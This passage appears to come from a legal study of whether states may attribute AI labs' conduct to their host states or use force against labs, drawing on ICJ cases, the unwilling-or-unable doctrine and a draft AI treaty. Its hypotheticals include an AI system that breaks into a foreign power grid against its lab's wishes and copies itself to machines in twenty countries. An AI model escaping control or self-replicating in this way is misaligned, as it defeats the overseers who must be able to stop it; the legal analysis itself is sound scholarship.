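When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, Iran first failed to prevent a private act and later adopted it. On November 4, 1979, the militants overran the embassy in about three hours, and no police officer or soldier tried to stop them. In *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), the International Court of Justice held that this initial attack was not Iran's act. Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's leader, had urged students three days earlier to "expand with all their might their attacks" against the United States and Israel, but the court thought this too general to authorize the seizure of an embassy. He reportedly telephoned the militants on the evening of the attack to congratulate them, but this did not make the attack official either.

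Iran was nevertheless responsible for failing to protect the embassy. It knew its obligations, had received repeated calls for help and had the means to respond. The International Court of Justice contrasted Iran's inaction with its response to other incidents. Revolutionary Guards had quickly freed the same embassy from attackers in February, and the police had protected it from a crowd on November 1. When militants invaded the Iraqi consulate in another city on November 6, the authorities promptly removed them.

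A could look for a similar contrast in B's conduct. If B had once made L shut down a runaway system within an hour because it was disrupting B's own banks, B could hardly claim that it was unable to stop a later one that remained in A's power grid for a week. The comparison would be inexact because treaties give embassies special protection and so demand more of the host government.

Khomeini's endorsement made the continuing occupation Iran's own act. It culminated in a decree of November 17 that used the occupation to put pressure on the United States, declaring that the hostages would stay until Washington handed over the former Shah and his property.

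Tsagourias describes adoption as retroactive, and the International Law Commission accepted that a clear and unqualified adoption could cover earlier conduct. But the Tehran judgment is a poor precedent for claiming that state B's approval today makes everything lab L did last month B's act, because the initial assault in that case remained private.

The judgment is also a poor precedent for using force, although the Court called the militants' takeover an "armed attack". In April 1980 the United States sent troops into Iran in a failed attempt to rescue the hostages, and told the Security Council it was acting in self-defense. The Court expressed concern about the raid, partly because it was already preparing its judgment, but said the raid's legality was not before it.

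### Praise for a national champion

The rule the Court applied in Tehran is now Article 11. Under it, a private act becomes the state's only "if and to the extent that" the state acknowledges and adopts it. The International Law Commission says a state can do this expressly or by its conduct. Opinio Juris' *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (2025) likewise describes explicit and implicit forms.

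Acknowledging a private act does not make a state responsible for it unless the state also adopts the act as its own. If B's government confirmed that L's system had caused a blackout in A and apologized, it would be admitting a fact without adopting the act. In 2005 the government in Belgrade condemned the Srebrenica killings after television stations showed a video of Serb paramilitaries shooting prisoners. Bosnia presented the statement as an admission of responsibility, but the Court treated it as political. The Court's vice-president dissented on this point.

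Approving of an act does not make a state answerable for it either. Tsagourias requires a clear and unequivocal endorsement. In his view, neither the Iranian president's reported congratulations to the leader of Hamas on the attacks of October 7, 2023 nor the Palestinian Authority's silence about them meets that standard.

B would adopt L's act if it endorsed and prolonged it, as Khomeini did with the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran. Suppose L's system had broken into A's grid without orders, and B's president announced that the system would stay there until A lifted its trade sanctions. B would be using the intrusion as its own means of pressure. It could also do this quietly, for example by ordering L's engineers to keep the access open and sending intelligence officers to use it. In either case, the intrusion would be attributable to B from that point, and A could claim that it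 had suffered an armed attack if the harm was grave enough.

Ordinary political support for a lab is very different from accepting legal responsibility for its work. In January 2025 President Trump hosted the leaders of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle at the White House to announce Stargate, a huge data center project. The next month Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs. Both leaders wanted the companies to succeed, and perhaps wanted some of the credit, but neither accepted legal responsibility for anything the companies had done.

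Stronger language, such as a declaration by B's president that L's new model was the work of the whole nation, might change this slightly. A could try to argue that B had adopted the model's development as its own. But Article 11 covers only the conduct that a state adopts, and B would not have adopted an attack that had not happened.

### Afghanistan and the case for treating hosts as attackers

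On September 11, 2001, al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Its leaders lived in Afghanistan, most of which the Taliban controlled. Nobody produced evidence that the Taliban had ordered the attacks, but the Taliban had knowingly given al-Qaeda a place to live and train, which lawyers call harboring.

The Taliban had received repeated warnings. In October 1999 the Security Council demanded in Resolution 1267 that they hand over Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, whom an American court had indicted over the 1998 bombings of two embassies in East Africa. In December 2000, in Resolution 1333, it demanded that they close the training camps. Both resolutions imposed sanctions. On September 20, 2001, President George W. Bush told the Taliban to deliver al-Qaeda's leaders, close the camps and let Americans inspect them, and said these demands were not open to negotiation. The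 Taliban asked for evidence and did not hand bin Laden over.

Meanwhile, the United States was gaining unusually broad support. On September 12, the Security Council recognized the right of self-defense in Resolution 1368 and warned that those "aiding, supporting or harbouring" the perpetrators would be held accountable. On September 28, it reaffirmed that right in Resolution 1373 and required every state to deny terrorists a safe haven. Neither resolution named Afghanistan or expressly authorized an invasion.

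NATO declared on September 12 that its mutual defense clause would apply if the attacks had been directed from abroad, and on October 2 it confirmed that they had. The foreign ministers of the Organization of American States went further on September 21, declaring in a resolution that Tsagourias quotes that those who harbored the perpetrators were "equally complicit in these acts".

On October 7, as the bombing began, the American ambassador John Negroponte wrote to the Security Council under Article 51. He reported clear and compelling information that al-Qaeda, "supported by the Taliban regime", had played a central role in the attacks. He wrote that the Taliban had made the attacks possible by letting al-Qaeda use Afghanistan as a base, and had refused to change their policy. American forces were therefore striking al-Qaeda's camps and the Taliban's military installations. Negroponte did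 not claim that the Taliban had controlled al-Qaeda or explain which legal rule connected the Taliban to the attacks.

Lawyers have filled that gap in several ways. One possibility is that states loosened the test for attribution, so that a government is responsible for attacks by a group it knowingly harbors. The American foreign ministers' statement and the African Union's defense pact both support this, and the pact lists harboring in support of terrorist acts as aggression. But holding a government accountable could also mean imposing sanctions on it. The International Court kept its effective control test in 2007 and made no exception for harboring. In its 2005 judgment on Uganda's war in Congo, it had also refused to treat Congo's inaction against rebels in a remote border region as toleration.

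Others regard Afghanistan as an exception. The attacks were exceptionally deadly, the Council had been making demands for two years, and only three states had ever recognized the Taliban as Afghanistan's government. Very few governments objected to the American response. This view explains why states accepted the war, but it doesn't provide much of a legal rule for later conflicts.

A third account is that the United States was defending itself against al-Qaeda, and that the fighting reached the Taliban because they stood in the way. This account doesn't require attributing al-Qaeda's attacks to Afghanistan. It is close to the contested doctrine that a victim state may act against an armed group if the group's host state is unwilling or unable to stop it. The account could explain the bombing of Taliban air defenses, but it explains much less well why the United States needed to remove the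 Taliban from power.

Negroponte's letter is consistent with both a lower bar for attribution and self-defense against al-Qaeda itself, probably because he had no reason to choose between them. The lower bar would be the most useful to A, since it would make B itself a target, but the Court's later judgments support it least.

### What is missing when the guest is an AI lab?

Suppose A sends B a long technical report arguing that L's next model will escape human control and cause a disaster. B's ministers ignore it. Even if harboring were enough to make a host responsible for its guest's attacks, A's case would lack most of what the United States had in 2001:

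- L has attacked nobody. Al-Qaeda had already killed thousands of people, so nobody had to predict whether it would.
- L has no plan to attack anyone. It may be reckless, but B is giving a home to a software company and not to an organization whose purpose is violence.
- B does not know that an attack is coming. The Taliban knew what kind of group they were sheltering, whereas B has received a disputed forecast from a rival that would benefit if L fell behind.
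- The demands come only from A. The Security Council has not told B to close L.
- B may not have refused every reasonable solution. Closing L altogether is a drastic demand, and B might accept inspections or a delay if A proposed them.

A could improve its case by making a specific request. If it asked B to disconnect one system from the internet for a month and explained why, a flat refusal would be fairly good evidence that B was not taking care. Even then, A could not claim self-defense, because there would still have been no attack.

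The comparison with Afghanistan would become serious if a team at L had deliberately blacked out A's cities and B had protected the team from arrest while it planned more attacks. Under a 1970 UN declaration on relations between states, a government must not acquiesce in organized activities on its territory aimed at terrorist acts involving force in another state. B's protection might therefore breach the ban on the use of force. Lawyers still dispute, in the case of Afghanistan, whether such protection is also an armed attack.

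The harboring argument would fit less well if the system was attacking A against L's wishes. L would be trying to stop the harm, so it would be odd to describe B's tolerance of L as harboring. A would have a better argument if B deliberately refused to cut the system's power. That refusal could be a failure of due diligence even if B had not adopted the intrusion as its own.

### Claims and countermeasures

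A breach of due diligence is a wrongful act by B, so A can demand that B end it and repair the damage. To get compensation, A would have to show that B's failure caused A's loss. This might be fairly easy if B had ignored a request to disconnect L's computers while they were attacking A's grid. It would be harder if a criminal had stolen the model and run it in another country.

Even if the International Court could not hear A's claim, A could ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion, as supporters of the climate case did. No state has a veto there. The opinion would not bind B, but it could clarify what due diligence requires of a government with powerful AI labs.

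A could also put pressure on B. Some measures are lawful even if B has done nothing wrong, such as expelling its diplomats or ending chip sales that no treaty protects. Countermeasures are lawful only if B has broken international law. A might suspend B's landing rights under an aviation treaty until B imposed proper controls on L. A would first have to call on B to comply, and normally also give notice and offer to negotiate. The measure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and A must end it once B complies.

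Article 50's ban on forcible countermeasures, which also covers threats of force, is the most important limit here. B's poor regulation of L therefore does not entitle A to bomb L's data center or threaten to. The ban fits the purpose of countermeasures, which is to persuade a state to obey the law again, because A can restore landing rights once B complies but cannot undo deaths or the destruction of a building.

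In a separate opinion in *Oil Platforms*, Judge Bruno Simma argued that the limit is not absolute and that a state facing hostile force too minor to count as an armed attack may take proportionate defensive military measures. The majority of the Court did not adopt his view. Even under that view, A would need to be responding to force, and B's failure to write adequate rules for L is not force.

Cyber sabotage is a harder case. If A briefly interrupted L's training run without damaging anything, it could argue that this was a countermeasure against B's failure to control L. A would have to prove that failure, and the interruption would have to be reversible as far as possible and aimed at making B comply. An operation that burned out the chips or cut power to a nearby hospital could well be a use of force, and B's breach of due diligence would not excuse it.

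## Can force be used against the lab itself, without blaming its state?

A's lawyers could instead argue that A may defend itself directly against L, without blaming B. B would then matter only as the place where L is located. The argument starts from the wording of Article 51, which requires the victim to be a UN member but does not specify who the attacker must be.

Older practice also helps the case for using force against a private actor without blaming its state. When Britain burned the *Caroline*, it did not accuse the American government of attacking it. Webster demanded proof of necessity, but he did not argue that only an attack by a state can justify self-defense.

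### What the Court decided and what it left open

The main obstacle is paragraph 139 of the ICJ's 2004 advisory opinion, *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall in the OPT*. Israel said its wall protected it from Palestinian attacks. The Court replied that Article 51 recognizes self-defense "in the case of armed attack by one State against another State", and that Israel did not claim a foreign state was behind the attacks.

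The Court's second reason was that Israel controlled the territory the attacks came from, so its situation differed from the one the Security Council had in mind when it affirmed the right of self-defense after September 11. The Court did not say whether either reason would have been enough alone. If the second one mattered most, the paragraph has little bearing on a country attacked from abroad, as A would be.

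Three judges questioned the first reason. Rosalyn Higgins wrote that nothing in the text of Article 51 limits it to attacks by states, and that the limit came from the Court's judgment in *Nicaragua*, though she accepted that it was now the law. Thomas Buergenthal also disagreed with that reason. Pieter Kooijmans thought the 2001 resolutions added something new because they affirmed self-defense without mentioning an attack by a state. He still agreed that Israel could not rely on them, because the attacks came from territory Israel controlled.

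The next year the ICJ decided a case in which the attacks did come from abroad. Uganda had sent troops into eastern Congo, at first with the Congolese government's consent. In *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), Uganda said it had been acting in self-defense from September 11, 1998, citing raids by the Allied Democratic Forces, a rebel group based in Congo. The Court found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government was involved in the raids, and held that Uganda had no right of self-defense against Congo. It then said it did not need to decide whether the law allows self-defense against "large-scale attacks by irregular forces".

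Kooijmans and Bruno Simma said in separate opinions that the Court should have answered the question. Kooijmans thought Article 51 did not stop the victim from defending itself if the raids were grave enough that they would have been an armed attack had an army carried them out. He thought it would be unreasonable to deny the right "merely because there is no attacker State". Simma agreed and wanted the Court to reconsider its narrow reading urgently, given what governments had done and said since 2001. Both were thinking of regions where the government had almost no authority, which is not the situation in California or Hangzhou.

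Other parts of the judgment weaken A's case however that question is answered. A Ugandan military document listed five reasons for keeping troops in Congo. The Court observed that the document mentioned no armed attack on Uganda that had already occurred, and that only one of the five reasons, neutralizing Ugandan dissident groups, was a response to past acts. It called the security needs in the document "essentially preventative". It added that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the article's strict limits, and that a worried state can go to the Security Council. A government that bombs a lab because of what its next model might do would have trouble distinguishing its case from Uganda's.

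### How the unwilling or unable doctrine works

Governments that claim a right to strike armed groups abroad usually say they may do so only if the host state is unwilling or unable to stop the group itself. In *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, Terranova calls a 2012 article by Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, the leading one on this doctrine. Deeks traced the doctrine to the law of neutrality, under which a country at war could act against enemy forces on neutral soil if the neutral country would not or could not deal with them.

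Deeks also tried to turn a vague phrase into a procedure. Once an armed group has attacked the victim state, or is about to, that state should:

1. Prefer the host's consent or cooperation to acting alone.
2. Ask the host to deal with the threat, and give it enough time to respond.
3. Assess how much control and capacity the host has in the area where the group operates.
4. Assess whatever plan the host proposes.
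5. Take into account how the host has behaved in earlier dealings.

The victim may skip the request if it has strong reasons to think the host is colluding with the group or would warn it. Even if all the answers support using force, the force must be necessary, proportionate and aimed at the group.

Bethlehem's principles reach much the same result by starting from consent. Under the tenth, a state may not act against a group in another country without that country's consent, and must make good-faith efforts to get it. The eleventh removes the requirement when the host is colluding with the group or is otherwise unwilling to restrain it, and the twelfth removes it when the host is unable to. In both cases the victim needs a reasonable and objective basis for its conclusion, and must have no other effective way to deal with an actual or imminent attack. A host that refuses to agree to a reasonable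 and effective plan may count as unwilling.

The state that wants to strike decides for itself whether the host had enough time and a good enough plan, and no court checks that decision beforehand. Tsagourias objects that neither "unwilling" nor "unable" has a settled meaning or standard of proof, and that applying neutrality law to private groups in peacetime is a considerable leap. He notes that Bethlehem's principles have not won broad recognition beyond the American, British and Australian governments.

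### ISIS in Syria

The doctrine's biggest test was the American bombing of ISIS in Syria, which began in September 2014. ISIS, an armed group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria, was attacking Iraq from Syrian territory, and Iraq asked the United States to lead strikes against it. Syria's government did not consent. On September 23 the United States told the Security Council that states must be able to defend themselves when the state where the attackers are based is unwilling or unable to stop them, and that Syria "cannot and will not" confront ISIS effectively.

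Canada, Turkey, Australia, Germany, Norway and Belgium also sent letters over the next two years, though their arguments differed. Germany and Belgium stressed that Syria had lost effective control of the area ISIS held, a narrower claim that would not apply to a government that controls its territory but refuses to help. Syria protested repeatedly that the operations violated its sovereignty.

The strikes on ISIS are a poor precedent for striking a company, because ISIS had an army, governed cities and was killing people in Iraq every day. A lab works from leased offices that the local police can enter.

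### The argument at the Security Council

In February 2021 Mexico invited governments to an informal Security Council meeting to give their views on the law. The chair's summary (Mexico 2021) records that 33 other states took part and that there was "no common view" on self-defense against private groups. The categories below follow the legal scholar Adil Haque's classification of the statements for Just Security.

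| Position in 2021 | Governments | What it would mean for a strike on L |
|---|---|---|
| The host must consent | Brazil, China, Mexico, Sri Lanka | A needs B's permission or a Security Council authorization |
| Force is possible where the host has no authority left in the area | Austria | No strike if B has a functioning government |
| A broad right against private attackers | Australia, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, the Netherlands, Turkey, the United Kingdom, the United States | A strike is possible in principle, if there is an armed attack |
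| Unclear | France, India, Norway, Russia and a few others | Depends on B's conduct, and perhaps on how exceptional the attack was |

Most UN members did not speak, and several that did avoided the question. Haque thinks that in 1945 Article 51 covered only attacks by states, and that such divided practice cannot have changed it. The opposite camp would point out that nine governments, including two permanent members of the Security Council, openly asserted the right. That support carries some weight, but the nine are a small fraction of the Charter's 193 parties.

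The American position would be the most useful to A. The United States holds that once a group has attacked and hostilities continue, a state does not have to show that another attack is imminent before each new strike. On that view, a single grave attack by L might allow A to carry out a series of strikes. The Netherlands and others would require A to show that an attack was still under way or that another was coming.

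The great powers' own statements would be awkward for them. China told the meeting that force against a private group in another country "shall be subject to the consent of the state concerned". If China bombed an American lab and claimed to be defending itself only against the company, the United States would quote that statement against it. But the United States could not easily deny that the doctrine exists, so it would have to argue that China had not met its conditions, which would probably be true. Russia said that if the host is doing what it can and is open to cooperation, the victim must ask for its consent, even if relations between the two are bad.

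Mexico (2025) set out the fullest objection by any government in a position paper sent to the UN that January. It argues that self-defense requires attribution to a state, and that neither general practice nor a shared belief among states supports the unwilling or unable doctrine. Mexico says other states' silence doesn't show that they accept the doctrine, because Article 51 reports are hard to find and the Security Council often fails to discuss them. It counts at least 78 invocations of Article 51 since 2021 and says the practice has spread well beyond counterterrorism.

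The paper overstates its case when it treats the Congo judgment as confirming that a state may not use force against a private group abroad without the host's consent or Council authorization. The Court expressly declined to answer that general question. But Mexico also argues that the term "non-state actor" is so open that a government could use it to present almost any group as a threat. This applies directly to labs, because a software company is a non-state actor, as is a university. If the label alone made a group a possible target, the ban on force would protect only governments.

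### Does it matter who the attacker is?

Tsagourias rejects the unwilling or unable doctrine as a legal basis but still thinks a state may defend itself against a private attacker. He treats an armed attack as a fact that depends on whether something of sufficient gravity has happened to the victim, not on who did it.

The usual reason for limiting Article 51 to attacks by states is that it is an exception to Article 2(4)'s ban on force, which binds only states. Tsagourias denies that it is an exception, because the right of self-defense is older than the ban, Article 51 says that nothing in the Charter shall impair it, and the drafters put it in a different chapter. He adds that the International Court examines a claim of self-defense first and turns to the ban only if the claim fails. Self-defense is also not a punishment for breaking the law, so it does not matter that the ban never bound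 the attacker.

These arguments have some support outside academia. Germany's Constitutional Court said in 2019 that reading Article 51 to include private attackers was "at least tenable". A cautious government lawyer would not want to claim much more than that.

If Tsagourias is right, A has a right of self-defense against the lab, L. That would explain why A may use force against L, but not why A may fire a missile into L's host state, B, which has attacked nobody. Tsagourias answers with Article 21 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which says that a lawful act of self-defense is not wrongful. He reads it as excusing incidental violations of the host state's sovereignty.

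Force can lawfully be used against the lab without blaming B only if the strike does not count as force against B, or if Article 21 excuses force against a bystander. In support of the first option, Tsagourias notes that states acting against armed groups usually deny any hostility toward the host, and that hosts have mostly complained about sovereignty instead of invoking Article 2(4). But he also cites an International Law Association report that takes the opposite view, that force inside a state's territory is force under Article 2(4) even when the only target is a private group. The report's view seems right, because a strike on a data center would endanger people nearby whoever its target was.

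The International Law Commission left open how self-defense affects third states. Under Article 26, nothing in this part of the Articles excuses a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot set it aside. Many lawyers think the ban on force is such a norm. Tsagourias replies that this is established only for the narrower ban on aggression. His theory may be correct, but A would be going to war on the basis of its least settled part.

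### Has L attacked anyone?

However the dispute about Article 51 is resolved, A can use force in self-defense only if an armed attack has happened or is imminent. Blaming L instead of B does not lower that threshold or make training a model an attack. The doctrine also requires the host to be unwilling to restrain *armed activities*. B's refusal to close a lab that has attacked nobody, or to halt its training run, is a disagreement with A about risk and does not meet that requirement.

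The case is easy to construct if people at L attack on purpose. Suppose the team that blacks out foreign cities has done it to A, killing hundreds of people, and is preparing to do it again. B neither ordered the attack nor helped with it, and A knows where the team is. Under Deeks's procedure, A would next have to ask B to stop the team.

B could probably stop the lab's work the same day. It can send the police, get a court order, freeze the company's accounts or have the power company cut the supply. The *Georgetown* article by Terranova says writers judge a host state's ability by factors including whether it meets its due diligence obligations, how it responded to earlier incidents, its general record of obeying international law and its resources. One writer it cites adds whether the host makes such attacks a crime, investigates them and prosecutes or extradites those responsible. The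 United States and China would do well on most of this list. In June 2026 one letter from the Commerce Department was enough to make Anthropic switch off two models for every user.

A might still be able to justify force by showing that B was unwilling to stop the team. If B received clear evidence, did nothing for a week and let the team black out another city, supporters of the doctrine could easily call it unwilling. If B arrested the team but refused to hand its members over, A would be angry, but it would no longer need to use force because the attacks would have stopped.

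Terranova worries about countries that really would be unable to stop an attack. The article predicts that armed groups will use AI in attacks that are hard to defend against, and that the doctrine would then expose the poorest countries to foreign bombing simply because they lack the technology to help. It proposes dropping the word "unable", so that a state could act without consent only if the host was unwilling. This would protect a small country that didn't know L was using rented servers there. But it would also leave A with no remedy in the situation the word was meant for, where the host honestly tried to stop an ongoing attack and failed.

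### A system that nobody can stop

In the fifth variant, L's system has broken into A's power grid against L's wishes. In a worse version, people are dying, and both L and B's government are willing to stop the system but have tried everything and are still failing. The "unwilling or unable" doctrine fits AI best in this case, because A can call B "unable" without accusing anyone of bad faith.

Tsagourias's theory only partly fits this case. It treats an armed attack as a fact "irrespective of its perpetrator", so it may not matter that no human chose the attack. But he also says that defensive force must be directed at the author of the attack, and here the author is either software or nobody. A could answer that it would aim at the machines running the system. That might justify hitting one data center, but it would not justify hitting L's headquarters, where the engineers are trying to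 help.

The practical problem is necessity, and it depends on where the system is running.

If the AI system is in one building in State B, B can probably stop it by cutting the cables or power or, as a last resort, destroying the data center. If B could do this but refuses because its banks also rely on that data center, B is unwilling, which strengthens State A's argument for using force. If B is willing but lacks a suitable weapon, it can ask A for help. A would then be acting with B's consent and would not need the "unwilling or unable" doctrine.

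If the system has copied itself to machines in twenty countries, B is unable to stop it, as is any other state acting alone. But bombing L's data center would fail the test of necessity because it would no longer end the attack. A would have to make a separate case for using force in each country with a copy, which means asking that country's government to act and showing that it could not. The same applies if a stranger is using a model whose weights L published a year ago, since A knows only that the model was once in L's building.

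The strongest case for striking a lab without blaming its state is probably a period of a few hours in which the system is still in one place but about to spread, B's officials are arguing with one another, and A has an aircraft ready. This could happen, but A would have to know within those hours that the system is about to copy itself, that B will not act in time, and that the bomb will destroy every copy.

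A might prefer to plead necessity instead. Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility allows this plea if breaking an obligation is the only way for a state to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It does not require an attack. In its commentary, the Commission cites the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-flagged oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. After other efforts had failed, Britain bombed the privately owned ship to burn the remaining oil. No government protested, and nobody asked whether the tanker's conduct was attributable to Liberia.

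But the wreck lay outside anyone's territory, and the crew had left. It might be a fair comparison for an AI system out of control on a ship or platform in international waters, but not for a data center in a suburb. The plea also fails if it would seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the obligation is owed, and Article 26 applies to it too.

### What B may do about it

Even on the view most favorable to A, it may use force only against L. It may not bomb B's ministries or army bases, and it has to stop when L's attack stops. The American-led coalition in Syria could keep to a similar limit because Syrian government forces did not seriously contest its aircraft. The United States and China both have air defenses that would contest A's. To reach a data center deep inside either country with aircraft, A might first have to destroy the state's radars and missile batteries.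 It would then be fighting B, even if it had told the Security Council that it was acting only against L.

B would probably call the strike an armed attack and claim the right to respond with force. It would have that right only if A's strike was unlawful, because there is no right of self-defense against lawful self-defense. Each government would be judging its own case, and doing so during the fighting. Tsagourias finds very few host states that have claimed a right to defend themselves against operations of this sort, and none of those he mentions acted on the claim. They were mostly weak states facing much stronger ones, so this is limited evidence of what a nuclear power would do.

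### The treaty that would allow a strike

One proposal is to settle the question in advance by treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI calls the draft a preliminary sketch and says its authors are not policy experts.

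MIRI's *Article XII*, on what the draft calls protective actions, cites the right of self-defense under Article 51 and says self-defense "may require pre-emptive actions" because of the scale and speed of the danger. A member may act against any "State or other actor", inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that the target is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the treaty's main rules. The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

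Except in emergencies, the draft allows force only as a last resort, after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The acting state must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. It may not take territory or change a government. Members promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression or retaliate for it.

On paper, the words "or other actor" make attribution unnecessary. The draft treaty also changes what permits force. Article 51 requires an armed attack, but under Article XII work on a forbidden technology is enough. The draft justifies this by declaring that such work anywhere is a threat to every member, which its first paragraph presents as an application of existing law. This is a large change to that law, because a training run is not an attack.

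*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) revises the text into an "agreement" led by the United States and China. Article XII still cites Article 51 and still reaches non-parties, but one safeguard is weaker. The first draft had an executive council review each strike and report to a conference of all the members, and the revised article leaves out the report. The council would start with only those two countries as members and act by consensus, so either could presumably block a finding against itself.

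In May, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) described Article XII as acknowledging a right to "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations". It gives Chapter VII of the UN Charter as its example of lawful military action and does not mention Article 51. In July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the proposal again under the same title in conference proceedings. They still say the political will for it does not exist.

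The authors defend the explicit wording by arguing that deterrence works better when everyone knows the rules, and that writing the power down allows them to limit it. Both points are reasonable, but the authors' precedents are less persuasive. The Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq all hit state programs, and none settled the law. The authors also cite the Security Council's powers, but those belong to the Council, not to individual states.

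### What consent can and cannot do

Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that validly agrees to an act cannot complain of it afterwards, as long as the act stays within what it agreed to. If A and B have both joined, B has agreed that A may destroy a data center in B where L is secretly training a forbidden model. A would need to show that it had kept to Article XII, but it would not need an armed attack, attribution, or a theory about private attackers. The reference to Article 51 therefore adds almost nothing between members.

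The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee is a partial precedent. In it, Cyprus accepted that Britain, Greece and Turkey each had a right to "take action" to restore its constitutional order. Turkey relied on that clause when it invaded in 1974, and lawyers still argue over whether "action" included force. Article XII is clearer on this point because it uses the words "military actions".

A harder problem arises if B changes its mind. In the Congo case, the ICJ held that Congo could withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops at any time and without formalities. The proposed agreement, however, requires a member to give twelve months' notice before leaving. If B's government saw the bombers coming and announced that it no longer agreed, A would say that B was bound for another year. B would reply that no government can give up in advance, for every occasion, its right to object to being bombed. Congo's consent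 did not come from a treaty with a notice period, so the judgment does not decide the point, but A could not be confident of winning the argument.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent, so an agreement among other states to allow strikes on B does not bind B if it stays out. Article XII of the agreement nevertheless refers to a non-party acting "in violation of" articles that it never accepted. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter duties, including the duty not to use force against B, prevail over their duties under any other treaty. B could treat the strike as an armed attack and defend itself. An ally of B that had joined the agreement would have promised not to retaliate, but might also have promised to defend B.

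This matters in practice because the rule is broad. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, and they estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took about four times that. A company in a country outside the agreement could exceed the limit by doing what dozens of labs did legally in 2025. Article XII would apply only if the company were also aiming at superintelligence, but A would decide whether it was.

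If almost every country joined, the agreement might eventually change how states read Article 51. Mexico concedes that the Charter's meaning can develop if its parties agree on the new reading. A pact between two great powers and their allies would include far too few of those parties.

Such a pact would open another route to force against outsiders. The Security Council usually cannot authorize a strike on a leading lab because the United States and China would each veto a strike on their own labs. If both had joined the pact, they could jointly ask the Council to declare a non-member's project a threat to the peace and authorize force against it under Chapter VII. Britain, France and Russia could each still veto the resolution. But if it passed, it would bind B whether or not B had joined the pact, and A would not have to call the strike self-defense.

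## What proof is needed, and what do strikes on private plants show?

Without such a treaty or a Security Council vote, A would have to justify its strike as self-defense, with evidence for each step of the argument. If the dispute reached a court, A would carry the burden of proof because it is the state claiming that an attack took place. B would not have to prove that L's project was private.

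### A missile and a mine in the Persian Gulf

During their war in the 1980s, Iran and Iraq both laid mines in the Persian Gulf. Kuwait put some of its tankers under the American flag so that the US Navy would escort them. On October 16, 1987, a missile hit one of these tankers, the *Sea Isle City*, and injured six crew members. Three days later American warships wrecked two Iranian oil platforms. The following April a mine injured ten sailors on an American frigate, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, and the navy attacked two more groups of platforms. The United States reported both operations to the Security Council as self-defense, and Iran sued the United States over the attacks.

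In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ (2003) required the United States to show that Iran was responsible for the attacks and that they were grave enough to count as armed attacks. Iran said that Iraq might have fired a missile used in the attacks. The Court did not have to decide which country fired it, because the American defense failed if the evidence left that question open.

The United States had satellite pictures of missile sites in territory that Iran had captured, an expert report on fragments of similar missiles, and a statement from a Kuwaiti officer who said he had watched the missile pass overhead. The Court found the pictures unclear. The fragments came from other missiles, and the officer gave his statement ten years after the event. Only the English text of that statement, not the Arabic, gave the missile's direction.

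Iran's president had threatened three months earlier to attack the United States if it did not leave the region, but the Court held that a threat did not show who had fired this missile. The Court also gave little weight to shipping and intelligence publications that blamed Iran, because many reports can come from a single source and are then no stronger as evidence than that source.

The evidence about the mine was stronger. Navies found other mines nearby with serial numbers matching those of mines on an Iranian ship. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since Iraq had been laying mines too.

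A's public evidence about L could easily be weaker than this. For example, the allegation that DeepSeek was helping China's military came from one unnamed American official, and more articles repeating it would not make it stronger.

The United States would have lost even with better proof of who fired the missile. It had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, which suggested to the Court that it had not considered attacking them necessary. The Court called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective" and allowed the United States no discretion in judging it. A government that bombed L's data center without first complaining to B about it would face the same objection.

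### How sure must A be?

The ICJ did not explain in *Oil Platforms* how strong the evidence had to be, and Judge Higgins criticized this in a separate opinion. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity and applied the same standard to attribution. That case was about genocide, so A could argue for a lower standard. But A would be accusing B of an armed attack to justify bombing it, which is among the gravest accusations one state can make against another.

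*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) describes the prevailing view as a sliding scale, on which a state needs more proof for a more severe response. The four legal scholars who wrote it, two Chinese and two European, disagreed about how much proof the law requires outside court. The Europeans found no fixed standard, but said a state that acts on a mistaken attribution risks breaking the law itself. The Chinese scholars thought the evidence must reach some threshold, though they could not say exactly where it lies.

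Countermeasures are usually seen as wrongful if the state taking them was mistaken about who was responsible, even if the mistake was reasonable. Lawyers disagree more about honest mistakes in self-defense, but the "strict and objective" test in *Oil Platforms* is unfavorable to A.

Governments that hide evidence benefit from a demanding standard of proof. Bosnia made this point after Serbia handed over minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out as military secrets. Bosnia asked the Court to order the full text and argued that Serbia should have to disprove attribution. The Court declined to order the documents, noting that Bosnia already had extensive evidence from the Yugoslavia tribunal, and left the burden of proof on Bosnia. A would have no comparable body of evidence about L.

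*Corfu Channel* is more helpful to A. The Court accepted in that case that a victim often cannot get direct proof from territory another state controls, and so may rely more freely on inference. The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Some writers on cyberattacks would go further and require the state where an operation began to prove its innocence, but Chen and colleagues agree that this is not existing law.

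### May a government keep its evidence secret?

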